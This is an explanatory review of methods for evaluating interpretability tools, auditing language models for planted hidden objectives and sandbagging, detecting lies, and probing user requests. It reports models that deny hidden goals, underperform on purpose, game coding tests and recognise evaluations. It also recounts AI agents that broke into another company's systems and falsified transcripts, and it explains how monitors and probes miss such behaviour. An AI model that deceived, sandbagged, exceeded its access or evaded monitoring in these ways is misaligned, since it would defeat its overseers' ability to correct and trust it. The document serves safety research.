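The second check was for validity. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known, and wrote artificial versions of three tests. A sparse probing task, for example, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing. A valid test should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as one of the two ground-truth scores, MCC or F1. Chanin measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so this check could not cover them.

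Sparse probing did fairly well. With 16 latents, its correlation with MCC ranged from 0.49 to 0.87, depending on the type of task. Easy tasks, however, left no room for improvement. Nearly all the SAEs were over 99% accurate at detecting single features, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

With the top 10 latents deleted, TPP's correlation with MCC was −0.03, so TPP was no use for telling which SAE had learned the right directions. The correlation was higher, at 0.42, on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn.

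SCR's correlation with SAE quality was 0.65 when it deleted 10 latents but −0.64 when it deleted 500, so with 500 deleted, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Chanin also built a perfect oracle, an SAE with the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and their exact strengths on every input. Even with 10 latents deleted, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

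The main SCR results in SAEBench come from deleting 20 latents, and at that setting the correlation was still positive. But the correlation also depended on the artificial data. In other versions of SynthSAEBench, it ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 with 10 latents deleted. Each of these versions had only five trained SAEs, so the exact values don't mean much.

### Scores that fall during training

For the third check, Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. The first group had two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, with an L0 of 50 or 100. A useful metric should improve as an SAE trains, and the differences in score between these four SAEs should be larger than the metric's random variation from one snapshot to the next.

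TPP scores fell during training for all four SAEs when the test deleted 50 or more latents. SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test deleted only 10. If these scores accurately measured SAE quality, researchers should have stopped training early or not trained the SAEs at all.

A metric can be valid even if its score falls during training, because some aspects of SAE quality might really decline. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, and this can make latents worse, for example through absorption. The argument against SCR is stronger because two different checks agree. When 50 or more latents are deleted, SCR scores fall during training and also run opposite to the known answers on SynthSAEBench.

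With 50 latents deleted, TPP is too noisy for a single comparison. With 500 deleted, the score is much less noisy relative to its size, but it falls as the SAEs train. More runs would fix the noise at 50, but at 500 they would only measure the decline more precisely. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

This weakens some of SAEBench's conclusions, because SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The advantages of Matryoshka SAEs on RAVEL and sparse probing are better supported, and the audit did not test the absorption metric.

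### The most reliable metric

Chanin found sae-probes to be the most reliable of the six. It works like the original sparse probing test but averages over 113 datasets rather than a handful. It also chooses how strongly to penalise large weights by cross-validation, which means testing the classifier on held-out parts of the training data. The original test keeps this setting fixed, so its results depend more on whether the setting suits the task.

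To measure how well each metric separated the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread between their average scores by the jitter within each SAE's scores. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes (depending on the number of latents), and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

SAE designers usually choose between much more similar candidates. The second group in this check therefore had four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested reconstructions they used at each training step. Chanin trained each version three times. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the versions. Four were basic scores such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and the overall RAVEL score. Even for sae-probes, the choice of version explained only about a quarter of the variation. The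 rest came from randomness in training and changes between snapshots.

On SCR and TPP at 10 latents, a different version won in each of the three training runs. Chance alone would produce three different winners on about 38% of metrics, so a researcher who ran either test once would have learned almost nothing about which version to choose. The metrics also agreed much less in this comparison. Their average rank correlation was 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

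The four Matryoshka versions may be about equally good, in which case a valid metric should show little difference between them. Without ground truth, researchers cannot tell whether a metric is missing a real difference or there is none to detect. Either way, they should not put much weight on small improvements in a SAEBench score, and much of the work on SAE designs consists of small improvements.

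The sae-probes metric also has limits. Like the original version, it ignores the latents' directions, so an SAE could score well and still be useless for steering. In the control experiments, an SAE with random weights scored 0.745, compared with 0.881 for the real one, so a fairly high score may reflect no learning. The 113 datasets are also the ones on which Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs gave no average advantage over ordinary probes. The metric can help researchers choose the best SAE for classifying text, but they would usually classify text as well or better without an SAE.

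### How far to trust the audits

Chanin used one language model, Gemma-2-2B, for the training check, and only three training runs for each Matryoshka version. The noise check covered four SAEs from three model families, and the patterns were broadly similar. A metric that passed all the checks could still have biases that nobody can measure without knowing a real model's features.

The ground-truth check depends on SynthSAEBench, which Chanin also helped to create. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set the overlap between its features to roughly what they would expect if a model the size of Gemma-2-2B had a billion features, but nobody knows how many such a model has. When they varied several of their other assumptions, the Matryoshka SAE usually still had the best latents. But when they made each feature's strength vary much more, the ordinary SAE with a penalty on its latents' values had the best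 MCC.

Korznikov and colleagues reached a different ranking from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso on the same benchmark, SynthSAEBench. Of the four SAE designs Korznikov's team tried, TopK recovered features best and Matryoshka worst. The team used its own training settings and a different recovery score, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included TopK. So even when researchers know the true features, their choice of settings and scores can change which design performs best.

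SAEBench's developers had already raised some of these problems, including the noise in sparse probing and the high TPP scores of SAEs for a random network. The suite now includes sae-probes, which removes some of the noise. Chanin thinks the other metrics could improve in the same way, with more datasets, more careful probe training, and a repeatable way of choosing latents instead of random sampling.

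Those changes would mostly make the scores more reliable. To test whether the scores are valid for safety work, researchers would need to check whether SAEs with higher scores are more useful for a safety task. Neither Chanin nor Korznikov and colleagues did this.

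## Tests on models with hidden or deceptive behaviour

SAEBench and MIB mostly use harmless tasks, and the researcher specifies in advance what to look for. Someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour would not know what was wrong with it, or whether anything was. Researchers can imitate this situation by training a flaw into a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can count how often the investigators find it.

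### Trojans in an image classifier

An early benchmark of this kind used trojans, which are planted flaws that make a network produce a wrong output when its input contains a certain trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A smiley face pasted anywhere in a picture nearly always made the network label it "bullfrog", and a real fork in the scene sometimes made it label the picture "cicada". Other triggers were changes to the style of the whole image, such as a wood-grain texture.

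The researchers first tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. They gave these tools images that already contained the trigger, which a real investigator might not have, but most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector that ignores the network. They then tested nine methods that generate images to provoke the wrong answer. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even the best method did not get people above 50%, and no method worked for the style triggers.

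Images of what the network's inner neurons respond to helped people less than images that maximised the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues think this is because several neurons together recognise a trigger, and studying them one at a time turns up many features unrelated to the trigger. Someone looking for a hidden flaw among thousands of SAE latents faces much the same difficulty.

### Auditing games

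In March 2025 Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which describes a contest of this kind with a language model. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it expected reward models to like, and to deny having this objective. A reward model scores answers during training in place of a person, and it has biases that another model can exploit. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rate the evidence that the model had this objective among the strongest for any planted flaw, because the model also exploited biases that its training had not covered.

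Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. SAEs were one of the techniques that worked, because the active latents gave investigators clues about the objective. Successful teams also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing its objective. The results are good evidence that access to the internals and training data helps, but they don't show how much the SAEs added for people who could also search the data, which an outside auditor might not be able to do.

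A human team can play a game like this only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. AI agents can start afresh every time, so Anthropic built some to do the auditing. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that holds hundreds of conversations at once found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent. Together they identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so this result doesn't show that the same methods would catch a model that hides it.

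*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could have. The other three performed normally but had odd habits that might confuse investigators. After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

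Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also responded to the harmless models' odd habits, and the investigators could not tell which warnings to trust. The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when everyone knew the answers. Taylor and colleagues thought the SAEs showed some promise but did not consider this strong evidence that SAEs would have changed the outcome.

The most effective method was to train a sandbagger on a single correct example from a test, which restored its full performance on that test and required no understanding of the model's internals. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a developer could use it to remove sandbagging but not to tell which models had been sandbagging.

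### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the auditing game into a benchmark that anyone can rerun. It has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who seem to work at Anthropic.

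There are four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two learned it from documents describing an AI system that behaves that way. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, using a milder method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates each model. It can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also has one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any of them is right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

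The black-box tools get the model to produce text that an ordinary chat would not. With prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's message instead of a reply. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Each of these tools also has an assisted version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied inputs and the agent gets all the results. The last black-box tool gives the agent conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditing program.

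There are five white-box tools. One lists the SAE latents that are active on 50 general questions. The logit lens converts an activation from the middle of the network into the words it already makes likely. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations. The other two steer the model, one towards honesty and the other towards confessing.

| Tool | Successful audits |
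|---|---|
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The assisted black-box tools beat every white-box tool. The results for white-box tools also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models:

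| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confession | White-box average, compared with chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged across the five white-box tools, the gains and losses relative to chat alone almost exactly cancelled out. Steering towards honesty lowered the average a lot, while the other four tools were on average about 3 points better than chat alone. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

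The leading black-box tool, assisted text completion, has a similar weakness. It succeeded in 87% and 83% of audits on the two groups of models trained on documents, but its overall average of 58% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may simply write more of them when given raw text to continue, so the high scores partly reflect how the researchers planted the flaw. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

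AuditBench also doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalized for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. In the UK game, the investigators failed mostly because they flagged harmless models. A tool that led them to flag even more could still do well on AuditBench.

### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without the agent, by having a language model judge whether the tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

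One reason is that the agent doesn't use its tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where it could use unassisted text completion, it never did. The assisted version works better largely because it does this work for the agent.

A tool can also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. With the Petri conversations, the agent found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But its success with a model that withholds information out of concern for animals fell from 60 runs to 37, because it relied on Petri's findings and explored less itself.

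Even good evidence may not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE tool found latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, about as good a clue as one could expect, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

SAEs did help in some cases. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 when it was given a list of active latents that included several about AI governance. It did better still with activation oracles, which raised the number to 14, and assisted prefilling, which raised it to 15.

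The gap also matters for SAEBench's automated interpretability score, because an investigator can have accurate descriptions of latents and still not know how to use them. But part of the gap may be due to the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the researchers chose it. They expect that stronger agents may need less help with their tools.

### Later results on AuditBench

Readers of the *AuditBench* post disagreed about how bad the results are for interpretability. One was surprised that training the models against black-box questioning had weakened the white-box tools about as much as the black-box ones, and saw this as real evidence against using white-box tools for auditing. Another partly agreed but thought the result counted mainly against current tools, because researchers had explored only a small part of what is possible.

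A later result supports the second reader. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new way of steering towards honesty, with a direction derived from different examples. On the AuditBench models trained on documents, the agent succeeded in about 83–91% of audits with this tool, compared with 35–39% for the original version, which makes it about as good as assisted text completion on the same models. So the original steering tool, the worst white-box tool in the first comparison, was a poor version of an idea that can work well. However, these models are easier to audit than the ones trained on conversations, which the result does not cover.

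Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. They trained it on hundreds of other models with known planted behaviours. An agent with the adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench audits. They reported 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of the AuditBench paper gives 58% for assisted text completion, so there may be no real difference between that tool and the adapter. The adapter needs access to the model's weights but doesn't explain how they work.

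Shenoy and colleagues also tried their adapter on models from the two earlier games. On an open-source copy of the Anthropic model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, the adapter named 16 of 52 specific behaviours, compared with 2 when the model answered without it. The adapter never named the objective that connected them, which was to get high scores from reward models. On the UK sandbagging models, 33% of the adapter's answers described some kind of sandbagging, but so did 16% of its answers on AuditBench models that do not sandbag.

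Some AuditBench models may not reliably show their planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them against a control, the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the control. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 of their Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than Llama without the added training did, but that is a weaker test. If a model seldom shows its planted behaviour, an audit can fail because there was little to find.

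### Detecting lies

Some researchers are trying to detect deception directly, as Schmidt Sciences asked, without first working out what a model is hiding. Testing a detector requires examples of lies, and a false answer isn't necessarily a lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute use a common definition, under which a model lies if it makes a false statement while believing that it is false. A model trained to answer that the sky is green would not be lying if it had come to believe this or had learned the answer as a reflex.

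Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to cover more kinds of lies than earlier tests had. It varies both the model's reason for lying and what the lie is about. For example, one model answers as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it, and another follows an encoded instruction but denies being able to decode it. Cooney and colleagues report that two common types of detector were close to chance in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors often fail on unfamiliar kinds of lies, particularly when the transcript contains no sign of the lie. Looking inside the model would be most valuable in those cases, because a person reading the conversation couldn't spot the lie either.

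Cooney and colleagues compared lying on instruction with lying learned in training. For the first, they told 31 models to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie, using only questions that the model answered correctly without either instruction. For the second, they trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before answering. In one case, the model notes in its reasoning that the user is a woman and uses this to choose the right word endings in a French translation, but when the user asks, it denies knowing her gender.

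They tested two probes. One follows a design from Apollo Research and is trained on true statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive. The other, which they invented, reads the activation at the moment the model answers the question "did you lie?" A third detector uses no activations. It asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspicious answer and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly clears, so guessing gets 0.5:

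| Detector | Lying on instruction | Trained lying |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo-style probe still tended to score trained lies higher than honest answers, with an AUC of 0.75. But the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary conversations, and that threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. Resetting it would require known lies from the model under investigation, which an auditor wouldn't have.

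The researchers also tried to find out why the probes got worse. When they instructed a model to keep the user's gender secret, rather than training it to, the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so training seems to have made the lie harder for that probe to detect. The Apollo-style probe did badly even on the instructed model, which suggests that it doesn't transfer to this kind of lie.

A language-model judge that read each model's reasoning and answer scored 0.82 on trained lies, far above either probe. But the researchers had used the same written reasoning to confirm that the models believed otherwise, and had discarded examples where the belief was unclear. This gave the judge an advantage it would not have with a model that leaves its reasons out of its written reasoning.

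Earlier probes may also have been less accurate than reported. Apollo Research had reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described, and that correcting this lowered the figure to 73%.

A probe may also learn to detect something that merely accompanies lying in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on models playing characters who hold false beliefs, and attributes the differences between the probes mainly to their training data. For example, a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly in a chat. Role-play also complicates the definition of lying, because a model that fully adopts a character may, in some sense, believe what the character believes.

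Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence, which a safety argument might need. They think a detector could still be useful alongside other auditing tools. For that purpose, it would only need to respond to misbehaviour in general, whether or not the model was lying.

### Whether planted flaws are realistic

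All these tests use flaws that researchers created, which may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues raised this concern about their own trojans, because planting one tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found conspicuous traces in 33 language models, each trained on one narrow subject. Comparing a model's activations before and after this training revealed the subject, even on unrelated text. Ordinary training covers many subjects and would probably leave much weaker traces.

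The best evidence on how much this matters comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* by Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), which Coefficient Giving helped fund. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come mostly from the training method.

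The success rate depended heavily on how the quirk was planted. With an activation oracle, an investigator identified the quirk about 41% of the time in models trained on it directly. The rate fell to 16% when the researchers instead trained a second model on the first one's answers, and to 11% with their most realistic method, which worked the quirk into one stage of the model's original training. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, a common recommendation for making planted flaws more realistic, had no consistent effect. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones, but a benchmark that plants all its flaws in one way could be misleading.

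Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The UK researchers trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that sandbagged without being deliberately trained to might reveal this in its reasoning, or might adapt to the investigators' methods and be harder to catch.

Tests of lie detectors are also biased because they leave out any lie that nobody yet knows how to verify. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the remaining lies easier to detect.

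The main argument for planting flaws in models is that researchers can then count the misses, since an investigator who finds nothing in such a model has definitely failed. With natural behaviours, they can't. Anthropic's auditing agent found Claude 4's tendency to drift into what the company called a "spiritual bliss" state, which nobody had planted, but there is no way to know how many other natural behaviours the agent overlooked.

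That argument justifies using planted flaws, but not treating a tool's success rate on them as an estimate of how often it would find real ones. The best tool on planted flaws may not even be the best on real ones, since several AuditBench tools helped with one group of models and hurt with another. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on flaws planted in many different ways and reporting how strongly each model shows its flaw. If a tool worked on all of these flaws, there would be more reason to expect it to work on a flaw nobody had planted.

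Researchers may also be able to get known answers from ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to test explanations of a model's behaviour, changing the input and checking whether the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts. The model's response to the changed input serves as the known answer, so researchers don't have to plant a behaviour. But someone must notice the behaviour first, so this method can't replace a test of whether an auditor would find a flaw that nobody suspects.

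## What AI developers use, and the dispute over what to measure

AI developers have to audit and monitor models whose flaws nobody planted. They can read their own models' activations and suffer the consequences if a tool fails, so the tools they choose are a useful check on benchmark scores. The check is imperfect because a company may use a method because its own researchers invented it, and it is more likely to publish successes than failures.

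### Audits before release

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before its release in 2025, the rate unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's interpretability team found a direction for test awareness by comparing the activations on a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

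Nobody knows the true rate, so this result can't be checked against it. Steering can also damage a model, so some of the misbehaviour could have been a side effect. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty of such work. Researchers can test for it by subtracting unrelated directions of the same size and seeing whether the rate rises as much.

A benchmark ranking would have been a poor guide for this audit. On AxBench, prompting beat simple steering directions by a wide margin, but a prompt assuring Claude that the situation is real might only make it more suspicious. SAEs did not beat the simple direction either, despite years of research. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, listed the audit first among the cases that had influenced him.

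In 2026 Anthropic added a more elaborate tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), to its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match, so an NLA has much the same objective as an SAE, but it represents the activation as a paragraph of text instead of a list of latents.

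Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions often mentioned being tested when Claude had not mentioned it. This happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, and on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in real conversations. This low rate is a helpful control, because a tool that wrote about tests regardless of what the activation contained would do so in real conversations too.

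However, the copy that writes the descriptions is a capable language model. It could infer from details of a contrived scenario in the activation that the scenario looks like a test, even if the original model had not. Flexible probes have the same problem. NLA descriptions also sometimes include details that are not in the transcript. Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for recurring themes and tries to confirm the findings by other methods, such as changing the prompt.

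The other main evidence came from Anthropic's own auditing game. An AI auditor with NLAs but no access to the training data found the model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other interpretability tools.

One use of NLAs is easier to verify. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and NLAs helped researchers find the training data responsible. Once they had the data, they no longer had to rely on the NLA's explanation.

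Neither audit relied on a score from a public interpretability benchmark. The NLAs were tried on problems from SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark measures coding ability.

### Monitoring users' requests

Google uses probes on live traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google then deployed in Gemini.

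The main argument for probes is their low cost. Having a second language model of similar ability check every conversation could double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations the first model has already computed. The team's best probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average, which can hide a short harmful passage. In this invented example, a harmful passage has 10 tokens that score 12 each, and every other token scores −1. A positive average triggers the monitor:

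```
100-token prompt:     (10×12 − 90) / 100       =  0.30   flagged
10,000-token prompt:  (10×12 − 9,990) / 10,000 = −0.99   missed
```

Taking the highest-scoring token instead would catch both prompts, but one odd token could cause a false alarm. Another of the team's designs takes the highest average over any 10 neighbouring tokens. In a simplified version without the learned weights, the harmful passage scores 12 in a prompt of any length, while a single stray token scoring 8 gives only (8 − 9) / 10 = −0.1.

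Kramár and colleagues also combined probes with a prompted language model, using two thresholds:

```
probe score at or below the lower threshold:  let the request through
probe score between the thresholds:           ask the language model
probe score at or above the upper threshold:  flag the request
```

When the probe sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty was large. Open Philanthropy had anticipated this kind of benefit in its guide for applicants.

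The team designed its tests around the needs of the service. They measured nine kinds of error, including false alarms on long everyday prompts and missed attacks that were spread over several messages. The team used long prompts, known jailbreaks and attacks from automated red teaming only in the final test, so neither the monitor's training nor its threshold could be tuned to them. False alarms on ordinary requests counted most. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, a monitor with a 1% false alarm rate would flag about 100 innocent requests for every malicious one, even if it caught every attack.

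Public research contributed to these probes through its baselines. Several of the designs build on the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a version of it in 2025, in a study comparing SAEs with ordinary probes. The attention probe, a baseline for SAEs, came closer to deployment than the SAEs did.

The deployed probes have a serious weakness because the new techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing the prompt until it gets past the defence. The probes are also designed to detect harmful intentions in the user, which is a different problem from detecting them in the model. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a more recent study of similar probes, leaves open whether they would work on a model that tries to evade monitoring,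 particularly if developers also use the probe's scores in training. Its labels come from a language model judge, so the probes may have learned some of the judge's mistakes. The evaluation excludes passages that the judge left unlabelled, which could make the results look better if those passages are the difficult ones.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced in December that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy white-box monitors.

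Part of the reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's safety report on the model, where Anthropic found that it was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

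This complicates the comparisons funders have requested between white-box and black-box methods. A white-box monitor might perform worse than a language model that reads the monitored model's written reasoning, then outperform it a year later because the next model being monitored writes down less of its reasoning. The first result would be correct for the model tested but would be a bad reason to abandon the white-box monitor.

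Anthropic also wants to use interpretability to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know why a model did something, and the model's own explanation may be unreliable. This need doesn't show that good interpretability tools for the job exist.

The investigation of OpenAI's most serious incident seems not to have used interpretability methods. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) searched the 91-page report by METR, an independent evaluator, and found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" never appear. METR relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched ways to falsify the transcripts, and about 7% of the ones METR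 evaluated contained small falsifications.

Henry sees this as a reason to look inside models. That is reasonable, but METR could not even query the main model involved, so the missing analysis may be due to poor access as much as poor tools. OpenAI says a monitor that reads written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Switching on this black-box method, which OpenAI already had, would have been the simplest remedy here.

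Developers still mostly choose their own tests for new interpretability tools. In October 2026, for example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described in *Circuits Updates* an improved way to read off the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In the project's own evaluations, they found it more reliable than two earlier versions at revealing the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They presented the result as preliminary and released the code, so others can check it. But a company that writes both the tool and the test may overlook the same problem in both, and public tests would make that less likely. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

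### The case for practical tasks

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar change a year before Anthropic announced its own. Google DeepMind recommends that researchers start from a safety goal and choose a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that stands in for that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, a suitable task is to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. Google DeepMind also advises researchers to try simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and to invent new ones only if those fail.

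The team chooses a task by asking whether success would make them believe they had made progress on the goal. Reconstruction at a given L0 failed this test. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that improved the score, but could not say what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but it was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The team learned more from practical tasks, including the harmful-intent task, where SAEs did worse than an ordinary probe.

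Google DeepMind wants to keep some tests of understanding alongside tests of usefulness. Its examples of good tasks include finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model, and predicting the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from acting deceptively. Open Philanthropy's request for measures of "intermediate progress" would allow both. The DeepMind team objects to intermediate measures that nobody has connected to a later goal.

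Practical tasks can mislead people too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that explicitly think something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark full of those cases and still miss real strategic deception.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older ambition of fully understanding how neural networks work. He thinks that understanding the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. A model that behaves well in a test may be well-intentioned or may have recognised the test, and could give the same answers either way. Someone who knew how the model produced those answers could tell the difference.

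Another argument is that researchers who don't know why a technique works can't tell when it will stop working. The steering direction for Sonnet 4.5 worked even though the people who used it understood little of what was happening in the model. A later model might represent test awareness in several places, or in a form that a single direction does not capture. The misalignment rate would then stay at 0% after steering, and auditors could easily mistake this for evidence that the model is aligned.

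Gao argues that the field is making progress towards simpler circuits that accurately describe what a network does. He points to OpenAI's work on circuit sparsity, which trains networks with most of their connections set to zero so that the remaining circuits are easier to follow. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire is also hopeful that frontier systems can be made understandable, though as an interpretability company it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

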